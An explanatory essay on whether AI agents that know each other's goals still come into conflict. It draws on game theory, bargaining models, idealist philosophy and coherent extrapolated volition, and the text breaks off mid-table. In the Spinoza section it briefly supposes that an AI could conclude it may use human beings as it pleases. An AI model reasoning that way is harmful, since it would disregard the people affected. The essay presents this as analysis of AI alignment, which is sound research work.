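# Does full knowledge of each other's goals end conflict between capable AI agents?

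## What full information about goals means, and what counts as conflict

Game theory is the mathematical study of situations in which each agent's outcome also depends on what the others do. Political scientists use it to study why states go to war when a settlement would have left both sides better off, and AI safety researchers now ask the same question about artificial agents. Suppose two AI agents share a computing cluster that has ten free hours tonight. One works for a drug company and wants the time to simulate proteins. The other works for a film studio and wants it to render a film. Each agent can read a file that states exactly what the other wants, including how much it would value a sixth hour if it already had five, and what it would give up to get that hour. Would they still fight over the ten hours?

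That depends on how much the file contains, and on what one is prepared to call a fight.

### Goals, games and common knowledge

An agent's goal, in this literature, is a utility function, a rule that assigns every outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The numbers also determine how the agent ranks gambles. Suppose the studio's agent assigns 10 to getting ten hours, 6 to five hours and 0 to none. It will then take five hours for certain over a coin flip between ten hours and none, because the flip averages only 5. A utility function need not be selfish. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* counts feeling guilt, as well as winning money, among the consequences that players evaluate. If the studio's agent cares at all about the protein work, its utility function already includes that concern.

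The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Foundations of Game Theory* (2015) defines a game by its players, the actions open to each, and a utility function for each. A player's payoffs are the numbers its utility function assigns to the possible outcomes. A player's strategy specifies its choice at every point where it has to choose. A set of strategies, one per player, is an equilibrium when no player would gain by changing only its own strategy. An equilibrium is stable in this sense, but it can be bad for every player. There may also be a Pareto improvement on it, which is a change that makes at least one player better off and none worse off.

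Players have complete information when they all know the game, including everyone's payoffs, and know that they all know it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) illustrates the second condition with a class whose instructor will be late. Every student may know this while thinking that nobody else does. Once one student says it aloud, everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end, which makes it common knowledge. On the cluster, suppose that each agent has read the other's file but does not realise that the other has read its own. The studio's agent might then invent a deadline, not expecting the drug company's agent to see through the lie. If the files were common knowledge, the lie would be pointless because the studio's agent would know that it would fail.

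The encyclopedia article *Game Theory* lists two standard assumptions that are easy to confuse. One is that the structure of the game is common knowledge. The other is that the players are rational, and that this is also common knowledge. An agent could accept the first and doubt the second, since it might know exactly what its rival wants but doubt the rival's ability to pursue it effectively.

### What the file leaves out

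The file contains an agent's goal but not its capabilities. It doesn't show, for example, whether the studio's agent can lock the drug company's jobs out of the cluster, or for how long. *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, Clifton's essay on artificial general intelligence (systems with broadly human or greater competence), uses "private information" to mean what one side knows about its own willingness or ability to fight that the other side doesn't. Willingness depends largely on goals, since it reflects how bad the agent thinks a fight would be. Ability doesn't, so two states could know each other's aims in full and still disagree about who would win.

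Game theorists sometimes blur this distinction because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports, the economist John Harsanyi argued that all uncertainty about the structure of a game reduces to uncertainty about payoffs. An agent that doesn't know whether its rival can lock it out can treat this as uncertainty about the payoff from a quarrel. But knowing the payoffs then requires more than knowing the goals. A goal assigns numbers to outcomes, such as having six hours, while a payoff table assigns them to combinations of actions, so filling in the table also requires knowing which outcome each combination would produce.

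The file also leaves out the agent's plan, which is what it is going to do tonight. The same encyclopedia entry treats doubt about plans ("strategic uncertainty") as separate from incomplete information. Sometimes a plan follows from a goal. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes two researchers choosing what to work on. One prefers a particular problem whatever the other does. Her colleague is happy with either of two problems so long as they work together. If he does not know her preference, he may pick the wrong problem and leave both worse off. If he knows it, he can predict her choice and join her. Knowing her goal is enough here, provided she acts on it, because her best choice does not depend on his. When each agent's best choice depends on the other's, someone who knows their utility functions may be unable to work out any plan from them.

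The last item is an agent's decision procedure, the rule or program by which it turns information into action. Two agents with the same utility function can have different decision procedures. One might demand all ten hours whatever it learns, while the other demands them only if it expects its counterpart to give way. If both demand ten hours on a given night, their plans match, and they differ only in what they would have done had they learned something else. People have no reliable way to show each other their decision procedures, but software might. Clifton suggests that advanced AI systems could copy themselves and let a counterpart inspect the copies until it is satisfied about which commitments are in place. An agent that can inspect its rival this way knows much more than the rival's goals.

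Full information about goals covers only the agents' utility functions. Complete information, in game theory, also covers their capabilities, meaning the actions open to each agent and what those actions lead to. Neither covers the agents' plans or decision procedures.

### Opposed goals and costly conflict

Two agents have opposed goals when some outcome that is better for one is worse for the other. By that test, the two agents on the cluster have opposed goals even if each serves its owner faithfully. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that aligning agents with different people is not enough to prevent conflict when those people's interests diverge.

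Wanting the same thing doesn't end conflict either if only one agent can have it. Hammond and colleagues say agents have a common goal only when they have identical preferences over outcomes, like teammates who win or lose together. Two copies of one program, each built to get the ten hours for itself, have identically worded goals but are opposed, because "itself" refers to a different agent in each copy. Such a goal is agent-relative, meaning that it refers to its holder.

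Goals can conflict to different degrees. Dafoe and colleagues arrange games along a line from pure common interest, through mixed motives, to pure conflicting interest, where any gain for one player is a loss for the other. They draw on a catalogue of the 144 simplest games, which have two players, two actions each, and payoffs reduced to a ranking from best to worst. The overwhelming majority of these games contain some common interest. Dafoe and colleagues say they believe pure conflict is also rare in the real world, but the catalogue does not establish this, because it doesn't show how often agents will meet each kind of game.

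Unlike opposition, which is a relation between goals, costly conflict is a property of outcomes. Clifton defines it as an outcome that all the agents involved like less than another they could have had. Hammond and colleagues use a closely related definition, under which conflict is any outcome that falls short of the Pareto frontier when the agents' goals partly overlap. The Pareto frontier is the set of outcomes where no agent can do better without another doing worse. Their definition includes lawsuits, wars and the exhaustion of a shared fishery.

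Under this definition, a fight that one side prefers to every available settlement is not a costly conflict, however much the other side suffers, so a world without costly conflict could still contain many victims. Clifton's example is an agent that acts out of pure spite, to minimise another's utility. Another would be an attacker strong enough to take everything without losing anything itself. Clifton thinks cases in which one agent loses nothing at all by fighting are unlikely on their face, and treats them as the far end of a scale. The more an agent enjoys a fight, or the less it minds one, the fewer settlements it will prefer to fighting.

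So the question about the cluster is two questions, which can have different answers. The first is whether the agents will stop being opposed. Reading a utility function does not by itself change it, so this depends on whether the agents revise what they want after learning each other's goals. The second is whether they will avoid outcomes that both of them dislike, which they might do while remaining just as opposed.

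### Four games with known payoffs

Four small games show how much knowing each other's payoffs helps the agents. In each game, both agents know all the payoffs, and each knows that the other knows them. The first number in each pair is the payoff to the drug company's agent, and the second is the payoff to the studio's.

| Game | Action A / action B | Both choose A | A against B | B against A | Both choose B |
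|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared interest | file in the east portal / file in the west portal | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | keep to the queue / jump it | 3, 3 | 0, 5 | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |
| Chicken | yield / insist | 3, 3 | 1, 5 | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Fixed sum | any claims on the ten hours | sum of 10 | sum of 10 | sum of 10 | sum of 10 |

In the shared-interest game, the cluster accepts a schedule only if both agents file it in the same portal. The agents want exactly the same outcomes. They can tell from the payoffs that they should choose the same portal, but not which one, because filing together in either is an equilibrium and neither is better. If they guess differently, each gets 0 instead of 1, so they can do badly without any opposing goals. "Conflict" is an odd word for this, and Hammond and colleagues call it miscoordination. They produced an example by training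 one language model on American driving rules, under which cars move right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, under which they move left. When paired in simulated traffic, the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the special training. When there is time, one agent can easily prevent this by announcing a side for the other to follow, since neither has any reason to lie.

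Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the Prisoner's Dilemma at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Its conventional payoffs are 5, 3, 1 and 0, which New World Encyclopedia's *Prisoner's Dilemma* also uses. Suppose each agent can keep to the cluster's queue or jump it. If the other keeps to the queue, an agent gets 5 by jumping and 3 by waiting its turn. If the other jumps, it gets 1 by jumping and 0 by waiting. Jumping is better either way, so both jump and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they could have had by waiting. This is the only equilibrium, and a promise that nothing enforces doesn't change the payoffs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* observes that the argument requires each player to know only its own payoffs. An agent that also learns its rival's goals can tell what the rival will do, but has no reason to change its own choice.

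Knowledge can even prevent cooperation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells David Hume's story of two farmers whose corn ripens at different times. Each needs the other's help to bring in the whole harvest. The farmer whose corn ripens later would have to help first, but she can see that her neighbour would gain nothing by returning the favour once his own corn was in. She therefore doesn't help, and both lose part of their crop. She might have helped if she had known less about him.

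Chicken is named after a contest in which two drivers head straight at each other, each hoping the other will swerve. It differs from the Prisoner's Dilemma only in that the two lowest payoffs are swapped. An agent that yields alone now gets 1, and both get 0 if they clash, say because the cluster suspends two accounts that insist on the same hours. The previous argument therefore no longer holds. Insisting is better if the other yields (5 against 3), and yielding is better if the other insists (1 against 0), so neither agent can choose well without a view of what the other will do. In both of the equilibria where each agent settles on a single action, one insists and the other yields. Both agents can tell from the payoffs that exactly one of them should yield, but not which one. If each thinks the other is likely enough to yield, both insist and both get 0.

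In the fixed-sum game, the cluster hands out all ten hours whatever the agents do, and each hour is worth one point to the agent that gets it. If one agent ends up with 7, the other has 3. Any change that helps one agent hurts the other by the same amount, so their interests are completely opposed. Costly conflict is still impossible, because no outcome is worse for both agents than any other. Hammond and colleagues leave such games out of their account of failed cooperation for this reason. Knowing the payoffs can't help the agents gain jointly, but it is unusually useful to each agent individually, because an equilibrium strategy in a two-player game of this kind guarantees a certain payoff even if the opponent departs from equilibrium.

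A conflict easily stops being fixed-sum, because the agents' utilities must always add up to the same total, and a fixed number of hours does not ensure that. Suppose both agents have the valuations given earlier for the studio's agent, with ten hours worth 10, five worth 6 and none worth 0. An even split is then worth 6 to each, while a coin flip for the whole night is worth only 5, so both prefer the split. Or suppose the machines stand idle for an hour while the agents argue. However they divide the remaining nine hours, both would have preferred some division of the original ten. The agents still compete for every hour, but both can now lose from a coin flip or a delay.

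There are three views about what happens when agents know each other's goals. According to the misunderstanding view, conflict comes from mistakes about what others want, and agents who fully understood each other would find that their goals were no longer opposed. According to the bargaining view, their goals would stay opposed, but rational agents would divide what they disagree about to avoid the losses from fighting. According to the incentive view, even rational agents who know everything about each other's goals still have some reasons to fight.

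## The view that conflict comes from misunderstanding

On the misunderstanding view, agents who fight over their goals have made a mistake, but people who hold the view disagree about what the mistake is. Some think that the agents' interests are already compatible and that they fight because they don't know this, so learning the facts would end the conflict. Others think that people really do want incompatible things, so the facts alone would not be enough, but that reasoning or discussion would change what they want until they agreed.

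Writers use "idealist" for two camps, which causes some confusion. In international relations, an idealist expects knowledge, law and public opinion to replace war. In philosophy, idealists include a British school influenced by Hegel, whose members thought that nobody could understand one person's will apart from other people's.

### Interests that already fit together

William Godwin, the founder of philosophical anarchism, expected government to become less and less necessary as knowledge spread, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William Godwin* (2000). His *Enquiry Concerning Political Justice* (1793) bases this hope on the theory that every voluntary act follows from an opinion. On this theory, a man who gets drunk for the first time believes, at that moment, that he has an excellent reason to drink. A murderer may change his mind fifty times in an hour, but when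 he resolves to kill, he thinks the case for killing is the better one. Godwin therefore treats a conflict between reason and appetite as a conflict between opinions. He hopes that the better-founded opinion will win in the end, and he holds that truth is irresistible once someone has properly understood it.

This explains how people might lose bad goals, but not why their remaining goals would be compatible. Later in the book he addresses this by claiming that self-love and concern for others, strictly examined, require the same conduct. A rich man who saw how little his luxuries added to his happiness, and how much labour they required of other people, would want to live more simply. But he does not expect people to be peaceful while property stays as it is. He writes that a man could not calmly watch others monopolise what he lacked unless he stopped having senses and appetites. He traces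 war to the same source, and asks what could make the countries of Europe fight if everyone had enough and nobody had too much.

Nothing could count against the theory of action, because when a speaker fails to convince someone of a truth, Godwin concludes that the speaker was not patient or clear enough. He also says that a person who can't follow a fully explicit argument is not strictly human. He is more careful about whole societies, where he admits that money and politics can make the worse argument pass for the better, and that a comet or another Attila could end the process early.

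Norman Angell's version of this view, in *The Great Illusion* (1910), is easier to test. He wrote about the naval race between Britain and Germany, in which each country was arming because it thought the other stood to gain by attacking. He thought peace campaigners had failed because they also accepted that an attacker would gain. They compared the conqueror to a thief, who does profit from his theft, and then asked the conqueror to act against his own interest.

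Angell denied that conquest brought any profit. Wealth in an industrial economy depends on credit and contracts, so a conqueror who confiscates property destroys much of what he came for. The collapse spreads to his own country because the two countries' finances depend on each other. If he leaves property alone to avoid this, the wealth stays with the people who already had it. When Germany annexed Alsace, Angell says, no individual German gained a single mark's worth of Alsatian property. He also notes that Belgium's three per cent bonds stood at 96 and Germany's at 82, so investors were paying more for the debt of a small state than for that of a great military power.

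The outbreak of war in 1914 does not refute Angell's *The Great Illusion*, though people sometimes treat it as if it did. Angell had called war futile, not impossible, and he expected peace only after Europeans generally came to believe this. By 1914 they had not, so the war is poor evidence about what would have happened if they had.

Jones (1915), in *The Economics of War and Conquest*, raised a better objection to Angell's theory during the war: if an invader must leave Britain exactly as he found it, then Britain loses nothing from an invasion and has no economic reason to resist one. People also defend their laws and language, but an invader may have motives other than property too. Angell argued that conquest can't transplant a culture either, since Germany could not make Canada German by capturing it. That argument applies to a conqueror who wants converts, but not to one who wants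 to empty the land or weaken a rival. Jones also notes that Angell limited his theory to nations that the industrial revolution had fully transformed.

In Angell's account, Europeans were wrong about what a war would bring them, and knowing each other's goals better would not have corrected that error. Britain could have known everything the German cabinet wanted and still gone to war over colonies, because both governments would have expected the colonies to bring gains that didn't exist.

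Other idealists wanted to remove other kinds of ignorance. Woodrow Wilson opened his Fourteen Points of January 1918 with a demand for open covenants, openly arrived at, and an end to private understandings between governments. He mostly wanted to expose promises and plans. The governments that founded UNESCO in 1945 came closer to the question about the two agents on the cluster. In the preamble to its constitution, they blamed "ignorance of each other's ways and lives" for the suspicion that had so often turned differences between peoples into war. Knowing each other's goals would remove unfounded suspicion. But suspicion can also be accurate, and Britain's conflict with Hitler did not come from exaggerating how bad his aims were.

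The historian E. H. Carr attacked all these arguments in *The Twenty Years' Crisis*, published in September 1939. He thought the doctrine of a harmony of interests came from prosperous people, who naturally, and usually sincerely, believe that what suits them suits everybody. Free trade suited nineteenth-century Britain because British industry was ahead, and British writers recommended it as good for the world. After 1919, the countries that were content with the peace settlement described peace as every nation's interest. Governments that wanted the settlement changed heard this as a request to let the others keep what they had.

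Angell can fairly reply that explaining why comfortable people find a belief attractive does not show that it is false, and that his claims about Alsace and the bond markets must be judged on their merits. He also needs only the narrower claim that conquest enriches nobody, not that all interests are in harmony. This reply works, but it gives up most of the view that conflict comes from misunderstanding. Two governments can both know that a war would ruin them and still want the frontier in different places. That knowledge gives them a reason to settle, but their goals remain opposed even as they do so.

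### Reason that changes what people want

Spinoza thought that people are at odds only so far as passions drive them, and that reason would bring them to agree. He tried to prove this in proposition 35 of *Ethics Part 4, Of Human Bondage, or the Strength of the Emotions* (1677), roughly as follows. When reason guides a person, what he does follows from human nature alone, which he shares with everyone else. He also judges correctly what is good. So people guided by reason do only what is good for human nature, and therefore for each human being, which means they always agree.

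The argument is weakest near the end. Bread is good for human nature, and so for each human being, but two hungry, reasonable people with one loaf still have competing needs. Spinoza needs a good that one person can have without leaving less for another. In proposition 36, he says that the highest good for people who live by reason is to know God, which everyone can possess equally. He asks what would follow if the highest good were not common to all, and answers that it has to be, because it follows from the essence of the human mind. A reader who doubts his account of the mind gets no other reason to accept the conclusion. He observes that people ruled by emotion, by contrast, often love something that only one person can possess, so they praise it but dread that anyone will believe them.

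Spinoza did not expect this to bring peace soon. He thought that people rarely live by reason and that only a stronger, contrary emotion can restrain an emotion, so a state has to keep order by threats. Godwin thought the same maxim, that only passion conquers passion, was empty, because showing someone that a thing is truly good already gives them a passion for it.

The Oxford philosopher T. H. Green replaced Spinoza's knowledge of God with a moral good. In *Prolegomena to Ethics* (1883), he argued that a person's true good lies in having a good will and in the perfection of human character, other people's as well as one's own. Nobody can get more of this good by taking it from someone else, so people who want it don't need to compete for it. They may still compete for what it requires, because education takes free time and books, and a society can run short of both.

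Bernard Bosanquet, who belonged to the same school, described a procedure for getting from what people want now to what they would all agree on. He wrote in *The Philosophical Theory of the State* (1899) that what a person wants at any moment is only part of what they want. To state it fully, one has to correct it by what they want at other times, and then correct it again to fit what other people want, once those people's wants have been corrected in the same way. Bosanquet called the result a person's "real will", and he thought that the institutions of a state embody a good deal of it. In his view, a state that forces a man to obey may therefore be making him do what he really wills.

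L. T. Hobhouse, a liberal sociologist, replied in *The Metaphysical Theory of the State* (1918). He had been reading Hegel in his London garden when German aircraft bombed the city, and he blamed the raid partly on Hegel's book. He objected that a man's corrected will is an ideal, what the man would want if he were more rational, when in fact he refuses. Calling this ideal his "real" will lets officials claim consent that he never gave. Hobhouse also rejected the step from one person's corrected will to a single will that everybody shares.

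Bosanquet could drop the word "real" and keep the rest of his argument, since people might still agree if someone corrected their wants in this way. But the procedure contains two corrections, and they need different defences. I have a reason to make my wants consistent with each other, since otherwise I will frustrate myself, but I have a reason to make them fit with yours only if I already care about agreeing with you. A selfish man with consistent plans could stop after the first correction, so Bosanquet would be assuming harmony by requiring the second.

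The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas replaced private correction with an actual conversation. In his 1983 essay on discourse ethics, everyone whom a rule would affect may speak, nobody may threaten or bribe, and anyone may question how the others understand their own needs. A rule is valid only if all of them could freely accept its effects on each person's interests. If the studio's agent argues that it should have the ten hours because it wants them, the drug company's agent can say the same, so both have to look for a reason that the other could accept. In looking, they may find that they want something different from what they first asked for.

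The parties may also find no reason that they all accept. Habermas distinguishes agreement, which the parties accept for the same reasons, from compromise, which each accepts for its own reasons. When people have no common interest to discover, he recommends fair bargaining. Some participants argue only to win. Habermas answers that people grow up and keep their sense of themselves by giving each other reasons, so nobody could stop doing this for long without harming himself. This is plausible for human beings, though a person can reason honestly with family and strategically with everyone else.

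### Would fully rational agents want the same things?

Michael Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) contains the most careful modern version of the claim. His argument does not assume that anyone is good or cares about agreeing.

1. A person has a reason to do something in a given situation if she would want herself to do it there were she fully rational.
2. To be fully rational she must have no false beliefs, have all the relevant true ones, and deliberate correctly.
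3. Correct deliberation includes more than finding means to ends. She also tests her desires against each other. She may acquire a general desire because it explains and justifies several particular ones, or lose a desire that fits with nothing else.
4. When people disagree about what there is reason to do, they treat it as one question with one answer. They do not think that one of them is talking about reasons-for-me and the other about reasons-for-you.
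5. They can be right about this only if all fully rational people would want the same things done in the same circumstances.

The fourth step describes what people assume when they argue, and Smith accepts that this assumption could be false. If desires would not converge, there are no reasons of the kind people argue about. He is optimistic because moral argument does tend to win people over. That is some evidence, but everyone in those arguments was human, with much the same emotions and upbringing, and social pressure can also produce agreement.

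The classic doubt comes from David Hume, who argued in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that reason alone never moves anyone to act. It is not contrary to reason, he wrote, to prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger". Godwin says that a man overcome by sensual passion will lose it if he is told that his favourite horse has been stolen, and he takes this to show the power of a mere proposition. A Humean would reply that the news affects the man because he cares about his horse. News that a stranger's horse had been stolen would probably not have the same effect.

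A Humean can agree with Smith that deliberation makes a person's desires more coherent, but object that it starts from the desires the person already has. Two people who start with different desires may both become perfectly coherent and still want very different things. Smith can answer that coherence demands more than it seems to. Someone who thinks that his own pain matters and yours doesn't has to explain the difference, and may find that he can't. The two sides cannot persuade each other about whether this failure makes his desires irrational or merely selfish. But Smith has the harder case to make, because he needs every starting point to lead to the same desires, and a single exception is enough for the Humean.

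Even complete convergence might leave people opposed. Smith's fully rational people agree about what to do in given circumstances, which can include a person's tastes and attachments. They could all agree, for instance, that a parent should save her own child first. Two parents who shared every principle would then still compete for the last seat in a lifeboat, each for her own child. Convergence ends opposition only if the shared goals are not agent-relative.

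### Relying on convergence only where it occurs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI safety, came to the idea of convergence by asking what the builders of a superintelligent AI should tell it to do. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) starts with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, unaware that the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would not help him. Extrapolating his volition means working out what he would want without mistakes like this one.

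The full proposal has the AI correct people's wishes by asking what they would want if they knew more, thought faster, and were more the people they wished to be. Suppose Fred plans to murder Steve and says that Steve is a danger to others. His real motive is hatred, but he believes hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his own. The man Fred wants to become would be horrified by the plan, so the AI does not count it among Fred's wishes. The AI also asks what people would want if they "had grown up farther together", since they change their minds partly by living and arguing with each other.

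So far this is close to Bosanquet, but Yudkowsky's AI acts only where people's corrected wishes cohere. Coherence depends on the strength of the wishes as well as on how many people hold them, so a weak and confused preference among 60 per cent of humanity might lose to a strong and clear one among 10 per cent. The AI needs less agreement to prevent something than to bring about something specific. If the wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, it stops or calls a programmer. Within two days of drafting these rules, Yudkowsky had doubts about building them in from the start, and he left those doubts in the published text. His design also allows for a chain of moral reasoning that would compel any human who listened with an open mind, though he does not expect there to be one.

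He also partly anticipates Hobhouse. He thinks that among humans, the matter is settled if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees. He allows an AI to go further because he worries that humans predict each other badly and like to meddle. But better prediction addresses only the first of these worries, and Fred has still not agreed.

The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* says one of the proposal's main problems is that human values may not converge. This objection is more serious for Smith than for Yudkowsky. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of the same proposal, addresses the case where values converge only partly. If nearly everyone would want not to be turned into paperclips but people would never agree about pizza toppings, the AI should prevent people from being turned into paperclips and leave the toppings alone.

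That works for toppings because each person can have a different one. It doesn't work when one person's gain is another's loss. In Arbital's example, you are getting juice for two people, but you can carry only one kind and there is no kind they both like. Arbital suggests choosing one that the first person likes and the second doesn't much mind, flipping a coin if necessary to decide whose preference wins. This is a sensible way to settle the disagreement, but the disagreement doesn't come from a misunderstanding.

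Such rules can go badly wrong. In 2023 Yudkowsky added a warning to the page, crediting Thomas Cederborg, about a procedure in which people bargain knowing that a randomly chosen person will become dictator if talks fail. Suppose one person in a hundred would create a hell for everybody else that is a hundred times as bad for them as the best future is good. If the best future counts as 1 and nothing as 0, an ordinary person's expected result from the lottery is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100, or −0.01. Since that is below 0, ordinary people would do better to let the one per cent have everything, as long as they did no harm with it. Everybody in this example knows everybody else's goals, and that knowledge lets the worst of them make the threat.

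Knowledge can also keep people from agreeing to use the procedure. Arbital compares such an agreement to one between two scientists who disagree about the mass of an electron by a factor of a million. Neither would let the other program his figure into an AI, but both might let an AI work out the answer from the evidence. In the same way, people with different morals could agree in advance to let an AI extrapolate all their volitions. Arbital concedes that this is easier before the AI has produced an answer, because someone who already knows that her extrapolated wishes would lose has much less reason to agree.

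### What each version needs from AI agents

These arguments are about humans, who share a biology and mostly want recognisable things. This may not be true of AI agents. Bostrom (2012) proposed in *The Superintelligent Will* that, with some caveats, an agent could have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it has for its own sake, however intelligent or unintelligent it was. If this "orthogonality thesis" is right, a highly intelligent agent could have rendering film as its only final goal, and making it more intelligent would only lead it to render more film.

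The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It leaves open which goals developers will produce, and an AI that learns from human writing might pick up goals that human arguments can influence. The thesis can also be true even if Smith is right, because an agent could be very good at getting what it wants and still lack something he requires for full rationality. In that case, we could infer little about how merely capable agents behave from the convergence of fully rational ones.

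The hope of UNESCO's founders applies to AI agents whose goals are already compatible. If the film needs four hours on the cluster and the proteins need five, ten hours are enough for both. The two agents may still fear a conflict, but reading each other's files would end that fear. Angell's argument applies only if fighting would leave the agents worse off by their own standards and they haven't noticed. His reason for thinking that fighting has this effect does not transfer easily to AI agents. A conqueror who seized a bank destroyed the credit that made it valuable, but an agent that seizes a processor can use it as well as the previous owner could.

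Godwin's argument requires truths about what is worth wanting that would move any agent that understood them, whatever it wanted before. Spinoza's requires the agents to share a nature that directs them towards a good they can all have at once, such as a mathematical proof rather than an hour on the cluster. He does not extend the argument to beings of a different kind. He grants that animals feel, but says that people may use them as they please because their nature is not like ours. An AI could use much the same reasoning to conclude that it may use human beings as it pleases.

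Bosanquet's and Smith's arguments both depend on goals being unsettled enough for reflection to change them, and on reflection leading every agent to the same goals. Reflection can change people's goals because their wants are full of gaps and contradictions, but an agent with a single consistent utility function may have nothing to correct. Habermas's argument depends on agents joining a discussion to find out what would be right. He can't argue that an AI would harm itself by doing otherwise, because its sense of itself need not come from living among others.

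Yudkowsky's proposal relies the least on the machine's own reasoning. Builders would give the AI the goal of carrying out what people would agree on, so it would not have to discover human values by becoming wise. The proposal does require people to agree on enough. Two AI agents that both had this goal, for the same people, would not be opposed, because of how they were built rather than anything they had learned about each other.

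## The view that rational agents who know each other's goals reach a bargain

Two governments that still want the same province after learning each other's goals might divide it peacefully, because a war would kill people and destroy property on both sides. On the bargaining view, rational agents would make such a deal, although the stronger side might get nearly everything it wants.

### Why both sides can do better than fight

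Fearon (1995) argued in *Rationalist explanations for war* that an explanation of a war has to show what kept the sides from making a deal. However a war ends, both sides would have been better off adopting the same settlement without fighting. They can't know in advance how the war will end, but they know they will lose something by fighting. Political scientists often explain a war by showing that each side expected to gain more than it lost, but this doesn't explain why they didn't settle instead.

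To show that a suitable deal exists before the war, Fearon treats war as a gamble over a territory worth 1. State A wins all of it with probability p, and otherwise state B does. Whoever wins, A loses a and B loses b from the fighting, measured in the same units. War is then worth p − a to A on average, so A prefers any peaceful share x larger than this. War is worth 1 − p − b to B on average, and B's peaceful share is 1 − x, so B prefers peace as long as x is smaller than p + b. Any division that gives A a share between p − a and p + b therefore leaves both states better off than they would be with war.

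These divisions make up the bargaining range. Its width is a + b, the total cost of the fight, so the range exists even if that cost is small. In Fearon's example, two players have $100 to divide. If they fight over it instead, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning the whole sum. A fight is therefore worth $30 to each player ($50 minus $20), so both prefer any split in which each gets more than $30.

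Now suppose one player has a 90 per cent chance of winning. A fight is worth $70 to that player. The other expects to lose $10 by fighting, so would rather hand over the whole $100. The players can still avoid a fight, but the weaker one may end up with nothing. The bargaining view predicts peace on possibly unfair terms that reflect what each side could get by force.

The costs depend on the agents' goals as well as on the damage, because Fearon measures them relative to the value of winning. Two states that expect to lose the same number of ships can have very different costs if one cares much more about the territory. Knowing each other's goals therefore helps the agents work out the costs a and b, but not p.

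If the players disagree about p, there may be no split that both prefer to fighting. If both are certain of winning, each thinks a fight is worth $80, and no split of $100 gives both of them that much. Before the war of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side a 50% chance. Japan knew more about both armies than Russia did, but the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had announced how good its army was. Full knowledge of Japan's goals would not have corrected Russia's estimate of its chances.

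Fearon also assumes that the agents don't like gambling for its own sake and that they can divide the prize or compensate each other for it. He thinks few leaders have been reckless enough to break the first of these assumptions, and names Hitler as a possible exception.

### Why informed agents would settle

A bargaining range doesn't guarantee that the agents will reach a deal inside it. In Fearon's simplest model, one state chooses a division and the other either accepts it or goes to war. If the first state knows the other's costs of war and chances of winning, it takes as much as the other will accept rather than go to war. The two avoid war, but the first state keeps everything they save by not fighting.

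In most negotiations the other side can make a counter-offer. The economist Ariel Rubinstein analysed this case in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model* (1982). In his model, two players take turns proposing a division, and each delay reduces the value of what they eventually get. Suppose the studio's agent and the drug company's agent are dividing the ten hours on the cluster this way, and every rejected offer uses up a tenth of the remaining time.

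1. The studio's agent proposes first. It has to offer the drug company's agent at least as much as that agent could get by refusing.
2. If the drug company's agent refuses, it becomes the proposer. It is then in the same position that the studio's agent is in now, except that only nine-tenths of the time is left.
3. So if a proposer can keep a share x, the other agent can get 0.9x by refusing, and the proposer has to offer that much. This gives 1 − x = 0.9x, or x = 1/1.9, which is about 0.53.

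The studio's agent proposes to keep 5.3 hours, and the drug company's agent accepts the remaining 4.7 at once. Rubinstein proved that this is the only possible outcome if the players ignore threats that nobody would carry out. They don't haggle because both can work out where haggling would lead. A more patient agent gets more hours. If the drug company's agent had a deadline, so that each delay reduced what it would get by a fifth instead of a tenth, the studio's agent could keep 7.1 hours.

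The players in this model know exactly how much each of them minds waiting. If they didn't, an impatient agent might turn down a good offer in order to look patient.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite showed that bargaining is harder when people don't know each other's goals. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading* (1983), a seller owns an object that a buyer may want, and each knows only what it is worth to them. Both can gain from a trade whenever the buyer values the object more than the seller does. But the seller gets a better price by exaggerating what it is worth to her, and the buyer gets one by understating what it is worth to him, so they sometimes fail to make a deal that would benefit both.

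Myerson and Satterthwaite proved that no trading rules can entirely prevent this if the ranges of possible values overlap, both parties can refuse to trade and nobody subsidises them. If each value is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, then under the best possible rules they trade only when the buyer values the object at least 0.25 more than the seller does. A seller who values it at 0.5 and a buyer who values it at 0.7 don't trade, although a price of 0.6 would have suited them both. The buyer values the object more in half of all cases, but they trade in only 28 per cent.

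This is good evidence for part of the bargaining view. The buyer and seller know everything except how much the other values the object, and this gap is enough to make them lose deals. If each knew the other's value, they could settle on a price in between.

In an online debate about superintelligent AI, one participant claimed that "sufficiently rational agents will never go to war". He argued that wars happen only because the two sides disagree about who would win. Rational agents, he said, would compare their evidence until they agreed on the odds and then divide the resources accordingly. Another participant replied that agents tell rivals the truth only when they have a reason to, and that the prospect of war gives them reasons to bluff. The first argument also doesn't account for agents who agree completely about the odds but still fight because one doesn't know what the other wants.

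### A fight over an unknown goal

Suppose that A and B both want a prize worth 1, and both know that each would win a fight half the time. A fight would do damage that B counts as a loss of 0.1. The damage to A would be the same whatever A's goal is, but B doesn't know how much A would mind it. A counts the damage as a loss of 0.1 if it is "resolved" and 0.4 if it is "unresolved". A fight is therefore worth 0.4 to B and to a resolved A, but only 0.1 to an unresolved A.

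B makes one offer, and A either accepts it or fights. A accepts if the offer is at least as good as fighting, so only two offers make sense for B.

| B's offer to A | If A is resolved | If A is unresolved | B's average if both are equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | A fights, B gets 0.4 | A accepts, B gets 0.9 | 0.65 |
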